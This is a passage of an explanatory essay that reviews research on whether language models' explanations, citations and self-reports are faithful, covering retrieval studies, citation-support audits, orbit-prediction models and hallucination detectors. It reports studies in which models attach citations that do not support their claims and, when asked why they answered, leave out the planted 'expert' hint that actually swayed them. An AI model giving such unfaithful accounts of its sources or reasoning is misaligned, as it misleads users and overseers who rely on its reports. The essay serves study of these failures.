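Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that their own system made little use of the passages it retrieved. The system answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" using seven Wikipedia passages, and it topped the public ranking for the task. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, its score fell only from 24.42 to 24.20 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with answers written by people.

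Human judges hardly noticed the swap either. With one sampling setting, 40% preferred the answer based on relevant passages, 33% preferred the one based on random passages, and the rest saw no difference. With a more random setting, slightly more preferred the answers based on random passages. The system's explanations read fluently in any case. When asked why almost all boats are white, it wrote that white paint is cheap and easy to clean, then added that many boats have an "airbreathing function" that helps them stay afloat.

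Krishna and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model ignored its documents. At least 81% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so the model often didn't need to look anything up. It also learned from answers by Reddit users who hadn't based them on those Wikipedia passages, so training did little to teach it to use the passages. The problem didn't show up in the ROUGE-L scores. Copying the question five times scored 20.0, more than an established retrieval system (16.1). Krishna's system also outscored the human answers (24.4 against 21.2), although judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

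The model was tiny by current standards, and its pretraining text consisted of books published before 1919. Modern models make much more use of the documents they receive. The experiment is still worth repeating with each new system because it tests the documents' influence by changing them. If an answer stays the same when someone swaps the documents for irrelevant ones, it doesn't depend on the original documents, even if it cites them.

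### Do the cited papers support the claims?

OpenScholar is the best-known attempt to tie scientific answers to documents. Asai, He and colleagues presented it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, which was later published in *Nature*. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer with citations, and evaluates that answer to improve it. Its developers at the research institute Ai2 built it because general systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). According to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*, the system's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

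Nature Asia (2026) reports that evaluators found the system's answers more helpful than experts' answers about 50% to 70% of the time. Length may explain some of this. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'* gives average lengths of 706 and 1,447 words for the system's answers and 424 for the experts', and adds that evaluators mainly liked the breadth and depth. An evaluator can prefer a fuller answer without checking whether the additional claims are true. Nature Asia also reports that, in a separate comparison of correctness, the system scored 6.1% above GPT-4o on a test its own developers had designed. The developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

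General models with web search do considerably worse at supporting their claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study of seven models by Wu and colleagues, in which 50% to 90% of responses included something their sources didn't support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the sources didn't support about 30% of individual statements.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models as research assistants. A program extracted each claim and its citation from the models' reports, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim.

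| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links will therefore nearly always find a real, relevant page, and may conclude that the claims are sound. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They think the models mix up facts when given too much material.

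The scoring was strict in ways that probably exaggerate the problem. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no citation. It also checked each source separately, so a sentence that combined two papers could fail against both even if together they fully supported it. Long research probably produces more sentences like that, which could explain part of the 62-percentage-point drop but seems unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers calibrated the judging model on only 50 to 100 of its decisions, so the exact rates are less certain than the gap between finding a relevant page and reporting it correctly.

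Models can attach citations that don't support the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studied citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, using activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from a different run to see how the output changes. Many components together determined whether a citation appeared, and none controlled it alone. The study didn't trace the components that produce the answer itself, so it leaves open whether a citation and the claim next to it come from the same process, or whether the model adds citations where they usually appear in text.

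People cite carelessly too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) notes that researchers cite papers they haven't read and include claims they haven't checked. Onweller and colleagues didn't give people the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models do worse than a busy scientist.

### Combining several papers

A literature review falls between a summary and an open explanation. It has sources, but its conclusions may not appear in any of them. Suppose a second invented paper reports that drug X stopped blood vessels growing in a dish. A reviewer of both papers could reasonably write that the drug may shrink tumours by cutting off their blood supply, although neither paper says so. Without the word "may", the claim would go beyond what the papers together support. Researchers could test it by giving the drug to mice whose blood vessels don't respond to it and seeing whether the tumours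 still shrink.

Models make far more mistakes when they combine documents than when they condense one. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems that search the web and write cited reports. Each system divides its work among several components, each a language model with a different job. The researchers used a language model to check whether up to 200 sentences or extracts from each component followed from the material the component had received. For sentences, it also checked whether the citations were complete.

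Components that worked on one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the component that summarised all the documents found for a query made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences. The systems use different models, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that weaker models account for much of the variation in the kinds of mistake.

A comparison within one of the systems, MS-Agent, suggests that the error rate depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 nano summarised single documents and made one mistake in 110 sentences. GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, wrote whole chapters from several sets of notes and made mistakes in 61.6% of its sentences. Some of these mistakes were only missing or incomplete citations, but 78% were claims that the notes didn't support, so nearly half of its sentences contained something unsupported. The automatic checker's labels matched those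 of human annotators for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so these rates are approximate, but the difference between the two tasks is too large to be explained by the checker's errors.

One component's mistake can also be passed on by others. In one case, the component that searched the web made up a claim, and two later components repeated it accurately. Checking either of those two against its input would have found nothing wrong. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving AI-Q's final writer extracts from the original pages instead of another component's notes. The share of claims that the citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the improvement is uncertain, but it makes sense to have the writer work as directly as possible from the original documents.

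Even an accurate review depends on which studies scientists have published. Suppose ten laboratories test a useless drug. Two see smaller tumours by chance and publish their results, and the other eight publish nothing. An accurate review will report that every published study found a benefit. *Generics in science communication* points out that experts who combine studies learn to correct for this bias and that language models may not, but it didn't test whether the models do.

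### Explanations that nobody has established

Retrieval helps most when somebody has already established the explanation. Astronomers have established that the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons, so a model that retrieves an astronomy textbook and summarises it faithfully will give that explanation, and the reader can check it against the textbook. If the search returned a web page that attributes the seasons to Earth's distance from the sun, an equally faithful summary would be wrong.

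For drug X, the two invented papers suggest a mechanism, but nobody has tested it in a tumour. More searching can usefully show that this experiment is missing, but it can't replace the experiment. The right answer to "How does drug X work?" is therefore that nobody has established it. A system that says the drug works through the blood supply is no longer summarising, even if each of its citations leads to a real paper about the drug.

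The biochemist is in the same position. A search could find the temperature and concentration at which her protein comes out of solution, which would make the model's explanation more or less likely. If she also tested the tube and gave the model her notes, it could summarise evidence about her own sample, but that evidence would come from her bench work.

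## Can a model be right about what happens and wrong about why?

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rule predicted orbits very accurately, but it gave no reason for them and didn't help with other problems. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed that the sun and a planet attract each other with a force

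F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. From this law and his laws of motion, an astronomer can derive Kepler's ellipses and also work out how an orbit would change if the sun were twice as heavy.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them.

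### From orbits to forces

They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and calculated every orbit from Newton's laws. They recorded the planets' positions once a week for half of the systems and once every six months for the other half. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, so that a model could learn orbits as GPT-3 learned text. Their model was a transformer like GPT-3, but far smaller, with 109 million parameters, and it was not trained on any text.

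The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that left each planet where it was.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new tasks, using only a few examples. Many rules can fit a few examples, so how the model fills in the rest shows which rules it tends towards. They call this test an inductive bias probe.

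For the general version, they made 100 small datasets in which the right answer was a simple function of the planet's state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared it with a reference program that had direct access to the state. A model that relied on the state would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. This model gave similar answers for some very different states, and different answers for some very similar ones.

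Vafa and colleagues next tested the model's predictions of force. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems with one planet each. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions.

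| Sample | Formula that the search found for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

According to Newton's law, doubling the distance between a planet and its sun cuts the force to a quarter. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance, so doubling it wouldn't change the force. Vafa and colleagues also ran the same search on the predictions of a reference program that had the true masses and positions, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

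They conclude that the model behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample, but they probably read too much into the formulas. The five samples were random selections of points from the same test set, and the predictions came from one fine-tuned model. If no short formula describes a set of predictions, the search will still return whichever one fits best, and a new selection of points will give a new formula. It is safer to conclude that no simple law, and certainly not Newton's, describes the model's forces.

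An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well without learning what produced its data. The models learned from lists of moves, and over 99% of their top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The model had kept enough information to predict the next move, which was all its training required.

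The transformer that had first learned to predict moves had still learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning, it could tell which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't first learned to predict moves. So a model can know only part of what lies behind its data, and in the orbit experiment too little of that knowledge carried over to forces.

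### Was the orbit test fair?

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no one could calculate the force from the planet's positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our solar system they rescaled the forces so that the masses cancelled out, and in the larger test they supplied the true force at two points on every test orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies whose masses were closer together. For that model, the search gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, a force that at least weakens with distance, though not in the way Newtonian gravity does.

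*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the model received its data. When training starts, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as the tokens for two random words, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the published orbit model had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from its tokens to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a model can't compute the distances between objects, which it needs to compute the force.

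They made three changes. They gave the model coordinates as continuous numbers, added noise to the positions during training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors, and limited how far back it could look. The reason for the last change is that, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which depends on the force. Two recent positions and the acceleration are therefore enough to find the next position. A model that can see a long stretch of orbit can instead fit an ellipse and continue it. Liu and colleagues report that their model did this when it had a long memory, and that it developed representations of Newtonian force when it had a short one.

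This shows that the failure isn't a fixed limit of transformers. It also supports the original warning, because the ellipse-fitting model predicted orbits successfully too, so its predictions alone wouldn't have revealed its method. Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving the sun the same mass every time and using short time steps. Half of the original sequences used six-month steps, in which a planet like Mercury goes round the sun twice, so a rule based on the last two positions would be useless. They also chose their changes knowing the right law, which a scientist studying something new wouldn't know.

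Fine-tuning might also damage the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) states this objection in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". If damage were the main problem, less fine-tuning should give clearly better results. Vafa and colleagues tested between 10 and 500 steps of fine-tuning on Othello. With more steps, the transformer became slightly less consistent about identical boards and slightly better at telling different boards apart. This shows no clear overall damage on Othello, but it doesn't settle the question for orbits.

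We can't learn much directly about large language models from these experiments. The orbit model never wrote an explanation, and the researchers inferred its "law" from numbers. A language model was trained on many statements of Newton's law and can state it on request. Doing so summarises what physicists have established, which is easier than recognising the law in unfamiliar data.

Vafa and colleagues tried this on a small scale with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around a sun, with an "outcome" at ten of them, and asked for the other outcomes without saying that they were forces. A model that guessed this could have finished quickly. In the sample prompt, multiplying the first labelled outcome by the squared distance between the planet and the sun gives 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives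 the outcome there. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

This test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it can't show what current models would do. It also left out a hint that scientists normally have, since people who measure a force usually know they are measuring one. It does show that being able to state a law and noticing where it applies are different abilities.

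### Advice that works for the wrong reason

Language models that write out their reasons can also succeed without understanding why. Chacón Sartori had Claude Opus 4.5 tune computer programs in a loop. At each step the model read measurements, proposed a cause for the current performance, chose one change from a fixed list and saw the result. An action counted as successful if performance improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the measurements changed as it implied they would.

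In one task, the model had to tune a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. It could choose from 12 changes, such as making a loop process several numbers at once (vectorisation). It received only coarse measurements, including how often the processor failed to find data in its cache (fast memory). In the other task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network. It could choose from 24 changes and received direct measurements of the error, the accuracy and the sizes of the training updates.

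| Task | Actions that worked | Stated causes that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning a neural network | 60% | 90% |

Since 72% of the compiler actions worked and only 41% of the stated causes matched, at least 31% of the actions worked even though the stated cause didn't match. By the same arithmetic, at least 30% of the steps with the neural network had a matching diagnosis but a change that didn't help.

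One of the compiler benchmarks, jacobi-2d, repeatedly updates each number in a grid using its neighbours. The model recommended vectorisation as a way to reduce cache misses. The program got faster, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so fewer misses can't have been the reason. Chacón Sartori suggests that the processor may have become better at loading data in advance, or may have carried out more instructions at once, but didn't measure either. An engineer could test the first suggestion by turning off advance loading and checking whether the gain disappears.

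The model's explanation was sensible, since slow memory is a common reason for slow programs and programmers often write about it. Chacón Sartori thinks the advice worked because the model has learned from decades of advice about compilers which changes tend to help. It can use that advice without any information about what is happening inside this processor. However, the best version of jacobi-2d was only 1.27% faster, so this is a clearer example of a wrong explanation than of a successful action.

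In the neural-network task, the model switched to a different training method, and training became unstable. It correctly identified the switch as the cause and tried to fix the problem by capping the size of the updates, but the error on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.17. The 90% for explanations is also less impressive than it looks, because much of the diagnosis was already in the model's input. When the updates have just become much larger, saying that training is unstable does little more than summarize the measurements.

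Chacón Sartori attributes the contrast between the tasks to how much the model could observe, but the experiment didn't vary this separately. The tasks also differ in the number of available changes, in how complicated the effects are, and in how much good advice exists online. A better test would use the same task throughout and make its measurements less precise. The sample is also small. The plan for the neural network lists ten steps, so the 60% and 90% may be six and nine steps out of ten.

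The measure of a correct explanation is only a proxy, because a measurement can change as predicted for an unrelated reason, and a real mechanism can be too subtle to affect it. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. The 72% is also hard to reconcile with an additional compiler test that varied how many earlier steps the model could see. The average success rate in that test was never above 33.3%.

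The percentages are therefore rough. Two tasks can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that an action can succeed without confirming the reason given for it. If the biochemist warms her cloudy tube on a model's advice and it clears, that is good evidence that temperature matters, but it doesn't confirm every step of the molecular explanation that came with the advice.

### When a model explains its own answer

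A user can also ask a model why it gave a particular answer. A correct explanation must then describe the model's own computation, and evidence about planets or chemical reactions can't show whether it does.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, another determined that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method correctly explains why 36 + 59 is 95, but the model hadn't used it. It had presumably learned the description from people explaining their own sums.

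Mistakes like this matter more when the user would want to know about the real influence on an answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model, in a separate question, why it had chosen its answer. Three of the four models studied attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

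The biochemist could run into the same problem if she mentions that a colleague suspects protein. The model may answer "protein" because of that remark and then give reasons from chemistry.

When a model's explanation leaves out the expert, the model might have written it without using any record of what swayed it, or it might have used that information without mentioning it. Both can produce the same text, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models. The paper argues that the usual kinds of internal evidence have innocent interpretations, and that each needs its own control.

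| Evidence that the explanation uses the real cause | Innocent interpretation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for writing any text | Try other parts of the same type and general importance |
| Copying internal values from the answering run into the explaining run changes the output | Any foreign values would change it | Copy values from a run in which the expert chose something else, or from one with a neutral sentence |
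| A researcher can read the expert's choice from the internal values | The information is there, but the model doesn't use it | Repeat the analysis with the expert's choices shuffled |

The evidence is then the difference between two effects:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here Δ(I_C) is the change in the output when a researcher alters the model's record of the expert's choice, and Δ(I_0) is the change after a matched alteration unrelated to that choice. The researcher also has to check that the two alterations were equally large.

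In the most promising result, a pattern of internal values in one model predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95, and altering that pattern changed the output more than altering a random one with a similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a control pattern to shuffled choices by the same procedure, altering it produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named.

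No test on the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the two alterations differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. A failed control supports only the verdict "not established", because the information might take a route that nobody tested, so Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that models have no access to the causes of their answers. The three main models are also small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

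By this standard, the mismatch in the addition example shows that the model's description was inaccurate, but not whether the model drew on its calculation at all when it wrote the description.

### Should models get credit for explaining?

Some researchers now use language models to explain human decisions. A model predicts what a person will choose and adds a psychological reason. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers are conflating different achievements. Predicting a choice shows that the model has captured a pattern, and giving a plausible reason shows that it can write one, but neither shows that the reason led to the choice.

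Wang says that researchers who want credit for an explanation should name the exact factor it is about and use evidence that bears on that factor. They should also rule out simpler systems that could have produced the same result, and claim no more than they tested.

Suppose a woman turns down a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100. A model predicts her refusal and explains that she is especially sensitive to losses. To test this, a researcher could add £200 to every outcome, so that she chooses between £200 for certain and a toss for £310 or £100. If she refused the first toss only because she might lose money, she should accept this one, as long as she sees £100 as a gain. If she dislikes risk in general, she should refuse again. If she simply compared averages, she would have accepted the first toss, which is worth £5 more on average than refusing.

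A simpler possibility is that the model is told what somebody chose and then makes up a reason. To test this, a researcher could tell the model that the woman had accepted the first toss instead. If it explained that choice just as convincingly, perhaps by saying she was attracted to large prizes, its explanation of the refusal would deserve little credit.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, published a month earlier, takes a more generous view of models' explanations in general. Choi thinks critics misunderstand the question "why did you say that?", because people who ask it usually want reasons that support the answer, not a report on the process that produced it. A person can't describe the activity of her own neurons either, and nobody concludes that she can't explain herself. According to Choi, if a model's training was consistent with a subject, its justifications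 are correct "in the same sense any causal explanation is correct", meaning they are consistent with that subject's structure.

The addition example supports Choi up to a point. Someone who asks why 36 + 59 is 95 wants the arithmetic, and the model's arithmetic was right. Its explanation was wrong only as an account of how the model computed the answer, which doesn't matter to a pupil learning to add.

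The expert experiment is less favourable. The models were defending wrong answers, so their justifications must have contained a false statement or a step that didn't follow. They usually left out the real influence as well, and those explanations neither justified the answer nor showed why the model gave it.

The jacobi-2d case is the hardest for Choi because the explanation was about the world, not the model's own workings. Vectorisation can reduce cache misses in some programs, so the model's claim was consistent with what programmers know about compilers, but it was false of this program. If "consistent with the structure of the domain" means only that an explanation doesn't conflict with general knowledge, then false explanations can pass. Elsewhere, Choi writes that a medical diagnosis is correct relative to the patient's condition, which suggests a stricter meaning. Under that meaning,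 someone has to check the explanation against the particular case, which brings Choi's position much closer to Wang's.

The orbit result also fits Choi's definition of knowledge, under which a system knows a subject if one fixed mechanism can give correct answers to an unlimited range of questions about it. The orbit model arguably meets this standard for the positions of planets but not for forces. Choi holds a model's justifications to the same standard as its answers, so even if a model is reliable about what happens, its reasons must be assessed separately.

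People often give false reasons for their choices, as the shoppers who picked the stockings on the right did. Psychologists therefore treat what people say about their motives as data to check against other evidence, and Wang asks for the same treatment of models. A scientist can still use a model's explanation as a suggestion, which Wang also counts as a real achievement.

Parts of this standard are easy to apply. Chacón Sartori already had a model name specific causes and checked them against measurements. The experiment lacked a comparison with a narrator, a second model that sees the same measurements and the change the first model chose, then writes down a cause without having made any decision itself. If the narrator's causes matched the measurements just as often, the match would show that the measurements were easy to interpret, not that the first model had acted on its explanation.

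## Can a false explanation be detected from the text or the model?

The biochemist can read an answer in seconds, but testing it at the bench may take hours. It would help if a program could warn her that an explanation was probably false before she acted on it. Such a program could compare several answers from the same model, examine the wording of one answer, or look at the numbers inside the model.

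### Asking the same question ten times

The best-known method compares several answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, started from the idea that a model without the information it needs will often answer differently each time. Counting different wordings would be misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Their program therefore groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do. The program then computes the entropy of the groups:

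SE = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of answers in group i. The full version of the method also uses the probability that the model gave to each answer.

Suppose the biochemist asks ten times why her sample turned cloudy. Five answers give protein as the cause, three give bacteria and two give salt. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If each answer gave a different cause, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

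Suppose somebody asks a model ten times why summer is warmer than winter, and it always replies that Earth is closer to the sun. All ten answers fall into one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero. Ten correct answers about the tilt of Earth's axis would also score zero. Like ten copies of the same textbook, the ten answers come from one source, the model's parameters, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are correct.

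Ten samples can also fail to show that a model's answers vary. A model that gives protein as the cause 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so in all ten samples (0.9¹⁰).

The method works fairly well on errors that vary from one answer to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model what the protein STARD10 does, its answers described the protein as an inhibitor of a growth pathway, a controller of the cell's skeleton, an inhibitor of genetic recombination and a regulator of fat metabolism. STARD10 actually transfers lipids, so only the last answer comes close, and the high entropy correctly indicated that the answers were unreliable. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. Guessing would give 50%, and the entropy of the exact wording gave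 69%.

These results are for models from 2023. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on some later ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was between 53% and 65%, depending on the question set, and 60% for biomedical questions. One possible reason is that later models more often repeat the same wrong answer. Another is that a language model labelled the answers right or wrong, and its mistakes would make the comparison less accurate.

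For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a program split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask GPT-4 those questions. An explanation could be checked the same way, but the program would also have to treat the causal link between claims as a claim. Otherwise, a false explanation could pass because each separate claim is true and GPT-4 answers the questions about it consistently. For example, Earth's distance from the sun varies and summer is warm, but the first doesn't cause the second.

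*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for hospitals and describes an answer as more trustworthy when the samples agree. That was true on average for the questions Farquhar and colleagues used, because many of the wrong answers varied from sample to sample. But semantic entropy doesn't protect against errors the model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from the training data, and Farquhar and colleagues themselves write that their method doesn't cover these.

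### Errors that survive rewording

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts wrong answers by what happens when somebody rephrases the question. The researchers took questions from TriviaQA and a similar test, SimpleQA, and put them to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B without any documents. If a model got a question wrong, they tried it again in 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They combined these with three instructions, such as "Return a concise answer only", and five settings for sampling. Each question then received one of three labels:

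- It is a semantic illusion if any of the attempts produced the right answer.
- It is expressed uncertainty if no attempt was right but the model said at least once that it wasn't sure or didn't know.
- It is a confabulation if every attempt was wrong and the model never expressed doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

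This use of "confabulation" is much narrower than the one adopted here, so "persistent error" is a clearer name. This use is also nearly the opposite of the one in Farquhar and colleagues' paper, where a confabulation is a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details. In their example, a model sometimes names the right target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Under the newer labels, the wrong answer would be a semantic illusion, because the model gets it right on another attempt. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the older meaning. A claim that a method "detects confabulations" can therefore mean different things.

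The researchers then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They also retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The methods received only the original questions, so the extra instruction changed the labels but not the methods' input. The table shows the share of wrong answers with each label and the results for methods that look for signs of uncertainty.

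| | Expressed uncertainty | Semantic illusion | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, three instructions | 2% | 62% | 36% |
| Share of wrong answers, "I don't know" added | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Missed by detectors, three instructions | 22.9% | 35.6% | 34.2% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" added | 30.8% | 35.9% | 50.4% |
| Corrected once detected, three instructions | 0.0% | 29.5% | 3.9% |
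| Corrected once detected, "I don't know" added | 0.4% | 30.4% | 2.2% |

The first two rows may be the most useful result for an ordinary user. Adding one sentence that invited the model to admit ignorance removed nearly nine in ten errors from the persistent category. The model still didn't know the answers, but it said so at least once.

The remaining 4% are the worst case, because the model keeps giving a wrong answer even when it is allowed not to. Seven detection methods missed half of these errors on average, though their results varied widely (the standard deviation was 33.5 points). With only three instructions, the detectors missed persistent errors about as often as semantic illusions, so the claim that persistent errors are harder to detect depends mainly on the second labelling.

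The claim that persistent errors are harder to correct is better supported, though the definition partly guarantees it, because an error that has already survived hundreds of attempts will probably survive one more. The researchers reply that the correction methods had no access to the rewordings and that the gap also appears in methods that don't use paraphrases. Their most informative result is that methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. Methods that changed how the model generated its answer, or reviewed the answer afterwards, corrected almost none. The researchers suggest that outside knowledge often fails because it doesn't contain the missing fact.

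The detectors also gave their highest scores to answers labelled as expressed uncertainty. A detector can therefore score well in a test by flagging questions on which the model will admit it doesn't know. Many tests would not reveal this. Of 91 earlier papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The researchers also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so.

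An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly even once in 450 attempts. The researchers take that as a sign that the model has the knowledge somewhere, but it could also be a lucky guess. Luck could explain the rarest successes but probably not the typical case, since for the median question with this label, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. About ten paraphrases were enough to reproduce most of the labels. More paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

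A bigger obstacle for science is that someone has to know the right answer before labelling can begin. The biochemist could reword her question 30 times, but she couldn't tell which reply was correct.

### When a false account uses the right words

Some detectors need only one question and one answer. They turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and check whether the answer's vector is where a good answer's should be. Embedding models learn to put texts close together if people use them in similar contexts, whether or not the texts are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" therefore get almost the same vector as answers to a question about Australia's capital.

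*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) tested this on 212 pairs of answers. Each pair had a verified answer and a false one of similar length that a non-expert had written from memory. The invented rules for the Roth IRA come from this set. In the basic test, a program succeeded if the true answer's vector was closer to the question's vector than the false answer's vector was.

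Four embedding programs succeeded on 69% to 78% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On HaluEval, in which ChatGPT wrote the false answers on request, they succeeded on 88% to 97%. Marín thinks text written under an instruction to be false carries traces of the instruction. That can't be the whole reason, because the programs succeeded on only 73% to 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote false answers to the same 212 questions, also on request. The questions or the quality of the false answers must also matter.

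A program trained to judge whether one text follows from another did worse, at 57.5%. This makes sense, since a false answer can still be a coherent reply to the question.

Invented mechanisms were sometimes easier to detect. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the non-expert wrote that it corrects protein folding, when it actually cuts DNA. The reply used words from a neighbouring field, such as "chaperones" and "refolding", which moved its vector away from the true answer's. The programs succeeded on 87.8% of pairs in subjects of this kind, but on 56.9% in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming.

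So a false explanation is easier to catch if it uses terms from the wrong field. The theory that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons refers to the sun, the Earth, its orbit and the summer, as the true explanation does. Answers that attribute the cloudy tube to bacteria or to protein also use ordinary laboratory language.

Marín also ran the detectors on TruthfulQA, where the false answers are popular misconceptions. Two detectors did worse than chance, ranking false answers above true ones in more than 60% of comparisons. The true answers in that test are longer, more cautious and less direct than the false ones, so reversing the two detectors' scores would make them appear to work, but they would only measure caution and would reject a confident true explanation.

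This is a small study by one researcher, and one person wrote all the human false answers. The program used to judge whether one text follows from another was also small, and a large language model might do better. Fixing these limitations wouldn't remove the basic difficulty, because a method that compares texts by how people use words can't check the texts against what they describe.

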